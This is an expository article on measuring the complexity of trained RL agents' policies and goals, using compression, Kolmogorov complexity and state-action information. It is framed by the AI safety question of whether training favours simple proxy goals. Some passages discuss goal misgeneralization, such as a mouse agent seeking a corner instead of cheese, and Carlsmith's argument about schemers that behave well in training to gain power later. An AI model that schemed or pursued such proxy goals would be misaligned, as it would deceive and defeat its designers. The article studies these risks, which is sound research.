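# Measuring how complex a trained agent's policy or goal is

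## What it means to say that training selected a simple goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In most current work the agent is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an observation into an action.

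Designers choose an agent's reward, but they do not directly control what the trained agent will aim at. Two agents can earn the same reward in training and then pursue different things when their surroundings change. People in AI safety often argue that training will tend to produce the simpler of such rival aims, which need not be the one the designers intended, but they seldom say how they would measure simplicity. One can compress a log of the agent's actions, count the weights that a behaviour needs, or write the goal as a formula and count the symbols. These methods measure different things, so they can give different answers about which of two agents is simpler.

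### Policy, goal, trace and policy table

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A goal is what the agent's behaviour is directed at, written as a reward or utility function. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses "reward function" and "goal" interchangeably for a function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to a state, an action and the next state. The training reward and the trained agent's goal are therefore the same type of object, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can be different functions. A proxy goal is one that earns the agent high reward in training but differs from the intended goal outside training.

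A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, with or without the states in which it took them. It covers only the states the agent encountered, some of them many times. A policy table lists the policy's action for every state once, in a fixed order, including states the agent has never encountered.

### Four things that can be simple

"Simple" can describe the record of an agent's behaviour, its policy, the mechanism in its network, or its goal.

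The record of what an agent did is the easiest to obtain but the least informative. A mouse that starts directly below its cheese leaves the record "up, up, up", whatever its policy prescribes elsewhere. The policy also covers what the agent would do in situations that the record doesn't include. The mechanism is the computation by which the weights produce the policy, and many different weight settings produce the same policy. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a small gridworld agent and found that the measured complexity of its network gradually fell late in training while the policy hardly changed.

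A goal can be much simpler than the policy that pursues it, or just as complex. "Checkmate the opponent" is a short goal, but a table of good chess moves for every position is enormous. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that any system, even a bottle cap, can be credited with the goal "1 if the system takes the actions it in fact takes, 0 otherwise". Written out in full, that goal is as long as the policy it was meant to explain, which is one reason why some methods add the complexity of the goal to the complexity of the behaviour given the goal.

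The same paper uses a maze example to distinguish mechanism from behaviour. A list of every turn through one long maze has a high description length (the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated code). A general path-finding procedure is fairly short, and it finds a path through that maze and every other maze.

### The claim as its authors make it

Hubinger and colleagues make one claim about policies and another about goals. The claim about policies is that when a task demands complex behaviour, training should, other things equal, favour a highly compressed policy that exploits the task's structure instead of memorising an answer for each input. They reason that training algorithms are "generally biased in favor of selecting learned algorithms with lower complexity". They attribute this bias to explicit penalties and constraints on the weights, to architectures that implicitly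 favour simple functions, and to limited capacity, which forces a network to get as much performance as it can from its weights. Their main example of a compressed policy is a network that searches for good actions at run time.

If every door in the training mazes is red, then "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and so may many other goals. Few of the goals that fit the training data also match the reward everywhere else. More of them match it only in training, so that group is more likely to include a very simple goal. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several misaligned networks will be less complex than any aligned one.

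Training can favour a compressed policy without favouring a simple goal. The pressure to compress acts on the whole network. It favours a simple goal only if the network stores its goal as a more or less separate part, and that part is a large enough share of the network for compressing it to matter.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that stayed competent in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal there. They expect proxy goals to be easier to learn than the intended one, perhaps because a proxy uses simpler features or gives reward more often. Frequent reward is not simplicity, so an agent that has learned a proxy is not by itself evidence that training selects simple goals.

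In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to tell from the words alone whether "yellow thing" is a simpler goal than "line". Inferring that colour must be simpler for this network because the network learned colour would make the simplicity claim true by definition.

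Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, has a name for a close relative of that move: "trivial simplicity", where "simpler" means no more than "more probable beforehand". His essay concerns schemers, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, but most of it applies to any claim about simple goals. He finds such discussions "often problematically vague", both about which notion of simplicity is in play and about the sense in which training selects for it. He separates two notions with real content:

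- Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python.
- Parameter simplicity is, roughly, the number of weights the network itself uses to encode the algorithm. He leaves open how exactly one would count them, but prefers this notion because weights are a resource that training really has to ration.

He also finds this rationing the most convincing reason to expect training to select for simplicity at all, because an algorithm that uses fewer weights frees the others for something that earns reward. He mentions a second possible reason, evidence that randomly initialised networks are already biased towards simpler functions, but says he has not looked into it in depth.

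Carlsmith then tries to estimate how many weights a model would save by having a simpler goal. He imagines a model with a trillion weights that uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each concept takes up at most about a million weights. But a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand its surroundings, so its goal only has to point to a concept it already has. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith treats these figures as an intuition pump and would not rely too heavily on the picture of pointers. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals but that the difference may be quite small. He adds that scheming may require extra reasoning, so a simpler goal could come with a more complicated mechanism.

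If he is even roughly right about the size, this is a serious problem for measurement, because a method that is off by a few hundred bits could not reliably detect a 50-bit difference between two goals.

### Kolmogorov complexity, and why real measures only bound it

The ideal behind re-writing simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string:

K(x) = min { |y| : U(y) = x }

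Here x is a string of bits, U is the language that turns programs into strings, y is a program in that language and |y| is its length in bits. If x is a policy table, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the table. K(x) depends on U, but Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that switching between suitable languages changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on x. That constant can exceed the difference in length between two short goals, and Carlsmith says it is unclear to him when one may ignore it.

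Nobody can compute K in general. The obvious method is to run every program up to about the length of x and keep the shortest one that prints x. But some of those programs never stop, and *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains that no procedure can decide which ones. We therefore can't always rule out that a short program that is still running will eventually print x.

The complexity of x can still be approximated from above. One method is to run the programs up to a time limit, record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far, then raise the limit and repeat. The recorded length never increases, and Shen shows that it eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

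No similar method can approximate complexity from below. Suppose some method could certify arbitrarily high complexities. A short program could then use it to search for the first string certified to have complexity above a billion bits, and print that string. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, contradicting the certificate. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that exhibiting a program establishes an upper bound, but that in general one cannot certify that the program is the shortest.

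If a compressor shrinks a policy table to 60 bits, decoder included, the table is simple. We learn very little if the compressor fails, because the table may have a pattern that it cannot exploit. This limits comparisons most, because upper bounds of 60 bits for one policy and 300 for another do not establish that the first is simpler. The second policy's true complexity may be 40 bits.

### Three policies over ten bits

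Examples where the right answer is known in advance are helpful. Suppose each state is a string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 equally likely states, and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Each deterministic policy can then be written as a table of 1,024 bits, which lists the action for each state in numerical order.

The first-bit policy outputs the first bit of the state as its action, so its table is 512 zeros followed by 512 ones. The parity policy takes action 1 when the state contains an odd number of ones. Its table begins 0110100110010110 and never settles into a repeating block, but one line of code can print it. The random-table policy follows a fixed table, drawn once at random from those that assign each action to 512 states.

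About 2^1018.7 tables have an even split, so 1,019 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. Fewer than 2^1000 programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so in any language chosen before the draw, fewer than one in 400,000 of these tables has a description that short. We can therefore be nearly certain that the random-table policy is complex, even though no general method could prove it.

The first-bit policy, the parity policy and the random table each take each action in exactly 512 states, so action frequency cannot distinguish them. The first two are both simple, but the first-bit policy uses one bit of the state and the parity policy uses all ten, a difference that program length mostly fails to capture. A measure that rates parity as about as complex as the random table isn't necessarily faulty, since it may be measuring how much of the input matters. We can't learn anything about goals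 from this example, because each policy is optimal for a reward of 1 for taking the action in its own table.

### The mouse and the corner

Elliott and colleagues study goals in a gridworld of 13 × 13 cells, where a wall around the edge leaves 11 × 11 cells to move in. A mouse and a piece of cheese occupy two different cells, which makes 121 × 120 = 14,520 states. The mouse can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of +1, discounted for each step after the first. Running out of time gives no reward.

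A mixing parameter α controls where the cheese is during training. The cheese is in the top left corner with probability 1 − α and in a randomly chosen cell with probability α. If α is 0, the mouse only encounters the 120 states with the cheese in the corner, which make up under 1% of the policy table. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same moves in those states, so no measurement restricted to them can distinguish the two goals. The goals can require different moves only in the other 14,400 states.

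The set-up comes from a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they later placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a little variety in training does not prevent this. In their version of the maze, standard training produced corner-seekers until about 10% of the training levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. They also prove that if the share of such levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from optimal performance, some policy that pursues the proxy goal (here, the corner) everywhere still counts as near-optimal. The proof does not use simplicity. It shows that the reward allows a corner-seeker, but does not explain why training produces one.

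Elliott and colleagues report on runs with α between 0.4 and 0.7, where the mouse usually learns to do more than seek the corner. Early in training, it moves up or left with equal probability. Later, it takes a shortest path to the corner, choosing one through the cheese if there is one. By the end, it goes straight to the cheese. Some runs skip the corner stage. A designer who stopped training in the middle stage would have a mouse that seeks the corner.

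The reward functions "the mouse is in the top left cell" and "the mouse is in the cheese's cell" are about equally short. If anything, the corner version is longer, since it has to name a particular cell. The policies differ more clearly in complexity. "Left until the wall, then up" reaches the corner using only the mouse's position, whereas reaching the cheese requires both positions and a comparison between them. If simplicity does explain why the mouse goes to the corner, it may be the simplicity of the policy alone.

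### What to ask of a measure

Four questions apply to any number that someone offers as the complexity of a trained agent.

- Which of the four things does it measure: the record, the policy, the mechanism or the goal? A low value for the mouse's policy is not yet evidence of a simple goal.
- Over which states? The corner-seeker's behaviour on the 120 corner states and its behaviour on all 14,520 can get very different values, and only the full table includes the states where the goals diverge.
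- In which direction does it err? The length of an actual description can only be too high. Measures of another kind, such as how often the action changes when one bit of the state changes, are not bounds on Kolmogorov complexity at all, and each needs its own answer.
- Can it tell two goals apart? The claim that training chose the corner over the cheese because the corner was simpler needs a value for both goals, including the one that the mouse did not learn. A measure that applies only to the network at hand supplies one of the two.

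## Compressing an agent's actions

Measuring the complexity of an action log doesn't require access to the network that produced it. One writes each action as a symbol, passes the sequence to a compressor and measures the length of the output. The usual compressors are based on work by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv in the 1970s.

### Cutting a sequence into phrases

Lempel and Ziv's 1976 method reads a sequence from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase is the shortest string, starting where the previous phrase ended, that has not occurred before. It therefore consists of a copy of an earlier string plus one symbol that ends the match. The number of phrases is the sequence's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

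Suppose a mouse in a gridworld makes twelve moves, where U is up and L is left:

U U L U U L U U L L L U

The first U is new, so it is a phrase by itself. The second U is a copy of the first, but UL is new, so the second phrase is UL. The next six moves, UULUUL, repeat the pattern that began at the first move. A copy may overlap the phrase it is producing, so one phrase can cover any number of repeats. The following L breaks the pattern, and the third phrase is UULUULL. The last two moves, LU, have occurred before, but the sequence ends there and they count as a fourth phrase:

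U · UL · UULUULL · LU

*Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (2013) describes this count as Kolmogorov complexity restricted to programs that can only copy and paste. The restriction makes the count computable, but it misses some patterns. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Stefansson and Johansson, 2021) gives the example of the sequence 1234567891011..., which a very short program can print although it has no apparent statistical regularity. A method that only copies can do little to compress it.

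LZ78, a later method by Lempel and Ziv, keeps a dictionary of earlier phrases. Each new phrase must be an earlier phrase plus one symbol, so LZ78 can't copy a string that crosses the boundary between two of them. It cuts the twelve moves into seven phrases, U · UL · UU · L · UUL · LL · U. LZ78 generally takes longer than the earlier method to detect a repeating pattern.

LZ4 and gzip both build on LZ77, which replaces a repeated string with the distance back to an earlier copy and the length of the match. Both search only a limited window of recent data. gzip then gives frequent symbols shorter codes. LZ4 skips this step, so it is faster but usually produces longer output.

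How well a log of actions compresses can depend as much on the storage format as on the behaviour. Coin flips are incompressible, but if each one is stored as a byte, gzip will shrink the file to less than a quarter of its size, because seven of the eight bits in every byte never change. A simple check is to shuffle the log, compress it again and see how much of the saving remains.

### From phrase counts to bits per action

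The entropy rate of a sequence is the average amount of new information per symbol, given everything that came before. For a sequence of N actions with C phrases, the standard estimate in bits per action is:

h ≈ C · log2(N) / N

Roughly, each phrase needs a pointer to an earlier position, which takes log2(N) bits. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem behind the estimate. The estimate converges to the true entropy rate as the sequence grows, if the source's statistics don't change over time and one long sequence is representative of the source. An agent that is still learning violates the first condition.

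Short sequences give poor estimates. For the twelve moves above, the estimate is 4 × 3.58 / 12, or about 1.2 bits per move, although a sequence with only two symbols can't carry more than one bit per move. Twelve identical moves make two phrases and give an estimate of 0.6 bits per move, when the correct value is zero. A sequence of 1,024 identical moves still makes two phrases, and the estimate falls to 0.02.

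Aragón-Pérez and colleagues tested the estimate on three simple random processes with known entropy rates. It followed the general trend at 256 symbols, and above about 1,000 it was almost indistinguishable from the true value. It does worse on other sources, such as mammalian DNA, where the phrase count started well below its long-run trend, so the error does not always have the same sign. They also warn that extrapolating from the growth of the count is unreliable, because the result depends heavily on where the fit starts. *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains* (2017), which is about behavioural data, describes an alternative that uses parsing lengths in a sliding window, but the theory behind it also concerns long sequences.

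A mouse in the 11 × 11 gridworld never needs more than 20 moves to reach the cheese. A single episode is therefore far too short to measure the policy's complexity by compressing its actions, and joining many episodes adds randomness from the starting positions.

Robot actions pose a further problem because they are real numbers, and compressors work on discrete symbols. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető et al., 2023) multiplies each value by 100 and rounds down, so an actuator (a motor or joint control) with a range from −1 to 1 has about 200 possible values. In most of the paper's tasks, the agent chooses 250 actions or fewer per episode, which is few for that many possible values.

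Rounding can also create or remove apparent complexity. If an actuator stays near 0.500 but jitters by 0.001, the rounded values flip between 49 and 50 and look random. The same jitter around 0.505 gives a constant 50. Halving the bin width adds about one bit per action for a noisy actuator, while one large bin makes every agent look constant. A compressed length therefore means little without the bin width, and it is worth checking whether a ranking of agents stays the same at a different width.

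### Rewarding agents for compressible actions

Saanum and colleagues put compressed length into the reward itself. They start from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that pays the agent for its task and also for acting somewhat randomly. Their version, LZ-SAC, charges the agent for each action that makes its recent history longer to compress:

δ_t = len(recent actions) − len(recent actions + a_t)

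adjusted reward = r_t − α · (log π(a_t | s_t) − δ_t)

Here len is the length after LZ4 compression, r_t is the ordinary reward, π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave the chosen action, and α is a weight (0.1 in most tasks). δ_t is the negative of the extra length, so an action that adds a lot to the compressed history lowers the reward, while one that continues a repeating pattern barely lowers it.

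A second version, SPAC, replaces LZ4 with a transformer that learns to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones. The log-probability the transformer assigns to the agent's action replaces δ_t, so the agent gets more reward when its actions are easier to predict. Unlike LZ4, the transformer adapts to the agent during training.

They compared both versions, LZ-SAC and SPAC, with plain SAC and with MIRACLE, an algorithm that penalises mutual information between states and individual actions. The tests covered eight simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run, with one million training steps and five random seeds per agent. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and MIRACLE in most tasks, often with a higher final return, and at worst it matched SAC. SPAC did best in two tasks but reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return in the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks. Making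 plain SAC less random did not raise its performance to LZ-SAC's level, so LZ-SAC's advantage doesn't come only from acting more deterministically.

They also measured return per bit, the reward divided by the entropy of the agent's actions over 50 episodes. SPAC had the best ratio in five tasks and LZ-SAC in the other three. This entropy depends only on how often each action occurs, so an agent that strictly alternates between two actions uses one full bit per action, even though its log compresses to almost nothing. The ratio therefore shows that the agents concentrate on fewer distinct actions, which is not quite the same as the compressibility they were rewarded for.

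With random noise added to observations, LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every noise level, largely because it also had the highest return without noise. At the strongest noise, its return fell to 28% of its noise-free level, SAC's fell to 30%, and MIRACLE's and SPAC's fell by smaller percentages, though Saanum and colleagues credit the compression term with some of LZ-SAC's robustness.

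In the last experiment, the agents observed their surroundings for the first 15 actions, after which a sequence model continued the episode from the earlier actions alone. The transformer generally did best, but continuations that LZ4 would compress well came close to it in the cheetah and walker running tasks. Running on flat ground is periodic and has few surprises, so past actions contain much of the information the agent needs. In the fish swimming task, uniformly random actions beat the transformer until it had 25 opening actions to work from.

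These results are evidence that good solutions to these tasks are often compressible, and that searching among compressible solutions helps. They don't show that ordinary training favours such solutions, because Saanum and colleagues rewarded the agents for compressibility. They also aren't evidence about goals, because a walker running away from something and a walker running towards something may use the same gait and produce the same action log.

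### Why a trace is not a policy

Each of the three policies over ten-bit states takes action 1 in half of the states, so if the environment draws states independently and uniformly, each policy's actions are distributed like fair coin flips. A log of 10,000 actions needs about 10,000 bits under any of the three, and no compressor can distinguish the policies from their actions alone.

The bits in that log come from the environment. The rule "copy the first bit" is very short, but the actions it produces are as random as the bits it copies.

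Compressing an agent's actions can also underestimate the complexity of its policy. A log of a thousand identical moves compresses to almost nothing, whether it comes from a program with a single instruction, a robot stuck against a wall, or a capable agent that met only situations that called for that move.

### Giving the compressor the states

One fix is to measure how many bits it takes to describe the actions once the states are known. Ideally, this is the length of the shortest program that takes the states as input and prints the actions. For the first-bit and parity policies, that program stays short however long the log gets. For the random table, it grows until the log has covered every state, then levels off near 1,019 bits, the size of the table.

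Practical estimates lose much of this. *Transfer Entropy Rate Through Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2019) describes how to compute a joint Lempel-Ziv complexity for several sequences. One could treat each state-action pair as a single symbol, estimate the entropy rate of the pairs and subtract the entropy rate of the states. But a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the pairs repeat exactly where the states repeat. The two phrase counts are therefore equal and the difference is zero, even for the random table.

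That difference measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are once the state is known. The complexity of the rule itself counts only once, so a rate per action averages it away. Agents that choose randomly are also harder to measure, because the biases of two such estimates may not cancel in finite sequences. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues correct for this in a related estimate by shuffling one of the sequences and using the result as a baseline.

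Total length is a better target than a rate, but compressing states and actions together with gzip helps little. Suppose each record lists the ten bits of the state and then the action. Under the first-bit policy, a match can reliably copy the right action only if it includes the first bit, and therefore also the nine bits between that bit and the action. Gzip therefore ends up memorising whole states, just as it must for the random table. A compressor that can learn "the action equals the first bit" would do far better, but it would need a model of how actions depend on states, and the total length would have to include the size of that model.

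### Compressing the policy table

The other fix is to compress the policy table instead of the trace. Researchers have also applied Lempel-Ziv counts this way to the functions that randomly initialised networks compute.

In numerical order, the first-bit table has three phrases: a single 0, then 511 zeros ended by a 1, then the remaining 511 ones.

The parity table is the beginning of the Thue-Morse sequence, whose entries give the parity of the number of ones in successive binary numbers (*Anti-power j-fixes of the Thue-Morse word*, 2018). Its first phrases are 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1100 · 1011. *Exploring the Crochemore and Ziv-Lempel factorizations of some automatic sequences* (Jahannia and Stipulanti, 2024) derives a formula for the position and length of every phrase, which gives 19 phrases for 1,024 entries. *On repetitiveness measures of Thue-Morse words* (Kutsukake, Matsumoto and colleagues,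 2020) proves that a slightly different way of cutting the table gives exactly 2n phrases for 2^n entries, or 20 for 1,024. A random table of this length has roughly 100 phrases.

If each phrase takes 10 bits for the position of the copy, 10 for its length and 1 for the new symbol, the first-bit table takes 63 bits and the parity table 399. The random table would take over 2,000 bits, which is longer than writing it out in full, and no method is likely to get it much below 1,019 bits. The measure separates the parity policy from the random table, as it should. But it also rates parity six times as complex as the first-bit policy, although one line of code can print either the parity table or the first-bit table.

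Part of that gap comes from the order of the states. When they are listed in Gray code order, each state differs from the previous one in exactly one bit, so the parity flips at every step and the parity table becomes 010101..., which has three phrases. If the states are shuffled, even the first-bit table looks random.

| Policy | Phrases in numerical order | Phrases in Gray-code order | Phrases in a random order |
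|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 3 | 3 | about 100 |
| Parity | 19 | 3 | about 100 |
| Random table | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |

Someone who knows the random table could also sort the states by their action and get three phrases for that policy, but the order of the states would then contain the information. To prevent this, one has to choose an order that a short rule can generate, and do so before looking at any policy. Even then, the parity policy gets 19 phrases under one reasonable order and 3 under another.

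The gridworld mouse is a favorable case for the method. Its 14,520 states are listed by the mouse's cell, row by row, and within each of those by the cheese's cell. A mouse that goes left until it meets the wall and then up has a table of 120 U's and 1,200 L's, repeated 11 times, which is four phrases. A mouse that moves to the cheese's row and then along it has a table of at least 90 phrases, because for each of 90 mouse positions the table contains a separate string that occurs nowhere else and forces a new phrase. The corner-seeking policy is therefore much simpler in this order, even though the two reward functions are about equally short.

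For a real trained mouse, the table has to list action probabilities, rounded to some precision. If it listed sampled actions, even the mouse's simple early rule of moving up or left with equal probability would produce random entries. Larger agents have too many states to list, and a random sample of states has no natural order, so the sequence of entries would again look like coin flips, as it did in the trace.

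### Planning with a limit on complexity

In planning, the complexity of behaviour can be part of the problem from the start. Stefansson and Johansson consider a robot in a known environment without randomness. From a given starting point, a plan is then just a list of actions, so the trace leaves nothing out for that start. They look for the list that maximises

total reward − β · K(actions)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and β sets how much complexity costs.

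The usual way to solve planning problems is to work backwards from the last step, which requires splitting the total into a part for the current action and a part for the rest. Stefansson and Johansson prove that K doesn't split like this. Suppose K were a sum of fixed amounts, one for each action at each step. Then an incompressible sequence of T zeros and ones, plus the same sequence with every 0 and 1 swapped, would have the same total K as T zeros plus T ones, because both pairs contain one 0 and one 1 at every step. But the first pair needs about 2T bits and the second only about 2 log2(T), so K can't be such a sum for long sequences.

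Saanum and colleagues can penalize each action separately because the penalty also depends on the actions before it. The current state, which is the policy's only input, is therefore not enough to fully predict the reward. When they gave LZ-SAC a memory of its past actions in three tasks, the results changed little.

One of Stefansson and Johansson's algorithms finds all the optimal plans, then searches among them for one with low estimated complexity. In square rooms with the goal in the corner opposite the agent's start, it finds plans that people would also call simple, such as going all the way right and then down, or alternating between right and down.

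Its estimates have their own bias, however, because the estimator cuts a plan into blocks of 12 actions and looks for repeated blocks. In a room of 20 × 20 cells, alternating plans score between about 36 and 40, while going right 19 times and then down 19 times scores 92, even though both kinds of plan are easy to describe in a few words. The alternating plan repeats one block three times, but the other plan has a block of rights, a mixed block and a block of downs, so no block repeats.

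Their second algorithm sets a hard limit on the complexity of each stretch of 12 actions. At the tightest limit, the robot can only repeat one action throughout a stretch, so it moves 12 cells at a time unless a wall stops it. When the goal is in a corner, the robot still reaches it because the walls stop it there. When the goal is in the middle of a 60 × 60 cell room, a robot at one starting point moves back and forth across the goal without stopping, and a robot at another stays where it is because it can't reach the goal. With a slightly looser limit, the second robot detours to the upper wall and comes down to the goal from there.

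The reward was the same in every run, so these differences come entirely from the limit on complexity. Someone who saw only the paths might conclude that one robot's goal was to visit the wall and that another had no goal.

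## How much an agent's actions depend on its state

A log of actions alone doesn't show whether its randomness came from the agent or from the environment. A different approach is to measure how strongly an agent's actions depend on its state. State-action information is the usual measure:

I(S;A) = average of [ log2 π(a|s) − log2 p(a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, and p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. The average weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs. If a driver brakes in one of every eight situations but always brakes at a red light, the term for braking at a red light is log2(1) − log2(1/8), or 3 bits. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call this term the policy cost and its average the policy complexity.

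The mutual information I(S;A) is the average number of bits of state information that the agent uses per action. It is zero for a mouse that moves up or left with equal probability in every state, even though its random sequence of moves would be hard to compress. For a deterministic policy, log2 π(a|s) is always zero for the action taken, so I(S;A) equals the entropy of the action frequencies. It then depends only on how often the agent takes each action, regardless of the rule it uses to choose them.

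### Trading reward against information

If state information has a price of β per unit, the best policy maximises

average reward − β · I(S;A)

Suppose first that p(a) is fixed. In each state, one then has to choose the action probabilities that maximise the average of Q(s,a) − β · (log π(a|s) − log p(a)), where Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. At the maximum, this quantity must be the same for every action in that state, because otherwise shifting some probability from one action to another would raise the average. Solving for the policy gives

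π(a|s) = p(a) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from its overall habits, p(a), and departs from them only as far as the reward justifies. With a low price it takes the best action in each state, and with a high price it behaves much the same everywhere. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, derive the same policy but use β for the inverse of the price, as is common in psychology.

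The formula doesn't give the policy directly, because p(a) is itself an average over the policy. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm (1972) starts with a guess for p(a), computes the policy from it, recomputes p(a) from that policy, and repeats the last two steps.

For example, suppose state 1 occurs 60% of the time and state 2 occurs 40% of the time. The reward is 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in state 2, and 0 otherwise. The penalty on information is 0.5 per bit. Because the penalty is per bit, the exponential is a power of two, so a reward of 1 multiplies an action's weight by 2^(1/0.5) = 4.

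1. Start with p = 0.5 for both actions. In state 1 the weights are 4 × 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.8. In state 2 it takes action 1 with probability 0.2. The new overall frequency of action 1 is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.
2. With p = 0.56, the probabilities of action 1 become 0.836 and 0.241, and its overall frequency rises to 0.598.
3. After about twenty rounds the frequency settles at 0.667. The agent now takes action 1 with probability 0.889 in state 1 and 0.333 in state 2.

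The first and last policies are both correct 80% of the time, but the first uses 0.268 bits per action and the last uses 0.249. The last policy uses less information because it makes more of its mistakes in the rarer state. Its reward minus its information penalty is 0.675, compared with 0.6 for always taking action 1 and 0.515 for never making a mistake.

Repeating the calculation at other prices traces out the whole trade-off:

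| Price per bit | Frequency of action 1 | Correct actions | Bits per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 60% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 94% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 80% | 67% | 0.05 |
| 1.71 or more | 100% | 60% | 0 |

The first quarter of a bit raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the remaining 20 percentage points take almost three times as much information. Curves of this type appear in rate-distortion theory, which describes how much detail a compressed message must lose at a given length.

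### From control theory to human choices

In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani trace the use of information theory for perception and action to W. Ross Ashby's work in 1956 and later work by Touchette and Lloyd. They compare a sequence of decisions to a coded message. One can redraw any maze so that every choice is binary, for example by replacing each junction with a roundabout where the agent either takes the next exit or keeps going. The path to a goal can then be measured in bits, one for each choice.

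They also extend this measure from one action to the whole future. Each step adds log π(a|s) − log p(a) for the agent's decision, plus a similar term for how far the next state departs from a fixed expectation. Their main result is that one can find the best trade-off between reward and this total by looking one step ahead at a time, much as standard reinforcement learning maximizes reward alone.

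Gershman and Lai use only the decision term and treat it as a limited mental resource. In their theory of "policy compression", people give up some reward to make their actions depend less on the situation.

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people online. On each trial, a subject saw one of three pictures and pressed one of three keys, and had to learn which keys earned a reward. In one condition, each picture had its own correct key. In another, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second, equally good key. Reward alone gives no reason to prefer either key for those two pictures, but the subjects chose the shared key more often (effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations). They also used less state information and earned more than in the first condition.

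Subjects preferred the shared key but were far from always pressing it. Always pressing it would have earned the maximum reward without using any state information, so under the theory, this is the best policy whenever there is any penalty for using that information. Yet state-action information fell by only 0.2 standard deviations.

In a third task, Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one. State-action information and reward both fell by about half a standard deviation, and subjects chose the generally useful key more often in states where it was wrong. In all three tasks, people who used more state information also responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The rival models that Lai and Gershman tested, which didn't penalize the use of state information, predicted the opposite relationship. Most subjects earned less than the maximum reward possible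 with the information they used, so the theory doesn't account for all their errors.

### Agents that pay for state information

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, build the same cost into SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state. Their version, MI-SARSA, keeps a running average of how often the agent takes each action, uses it as p(a), and replaces the reward at each step with

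r − β · (log π(a|s) − log p(a))

The experiments used two small gridworlds. In an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, the agent gets +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a hole and −1 per step. In the 4 × 12 Cliff Walking task, it gets −1 per step and −100 for stepping off the cliff. The experiments varied β from 0 to 5, with 50 random seeds, and each agent had 1,000 training episodes followed by 100 evaluation episodes. In both tasks, agents that used less state information received less reward.

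Wu and Sims also predict a reaction time for each state, equal to a small constant plus the average policy cost in that state. A lower policy cost therefore always gives a faster predicted reaction time. They set both constants in the formula arbitrarily and did not fit it to human data. Their more informative result is that when using information is heavily penalized, the policy cost remains near the holes and the goal in Frozen Lake and along the narrow path above the cliff.

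A further experiment moved each agent through 20 variants of its environment, with 100 episodes in each. Agents with a low β lost more reward immediately after a switch but reached a higher return by the end of each variant. Agents with a high β lost less, and sometimes improved after a switch, though Wu and Sims warn that this can mean they hadn't finished learning in the previous variant.

In the first experiment, the task reward was the same at every β, but the learned policies used very different amounts of state information. An agent's state-action information therefore can't be inferred from its task reward without also knowing how heavily it was penalized for using information.

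MI-SARSA charges for each action separately, so an agent walking down a straight corridor may keep paying for information that it could have predicted. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, avoid this by compressing whole sequences of states. Their agent turns each state into an internal representation z and learns to predict the next representation from the current one and its action. The cost at each step is

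log φ(z_t | s_t) − log m(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where φ is the encoder that produces the representation and m is the prediction. If the prediction is good, the new state costs little. Saanum and colleagues' transformer predicts the agent's next action from its past actions, whereas this model predicts what the agent will need to know about its next state.

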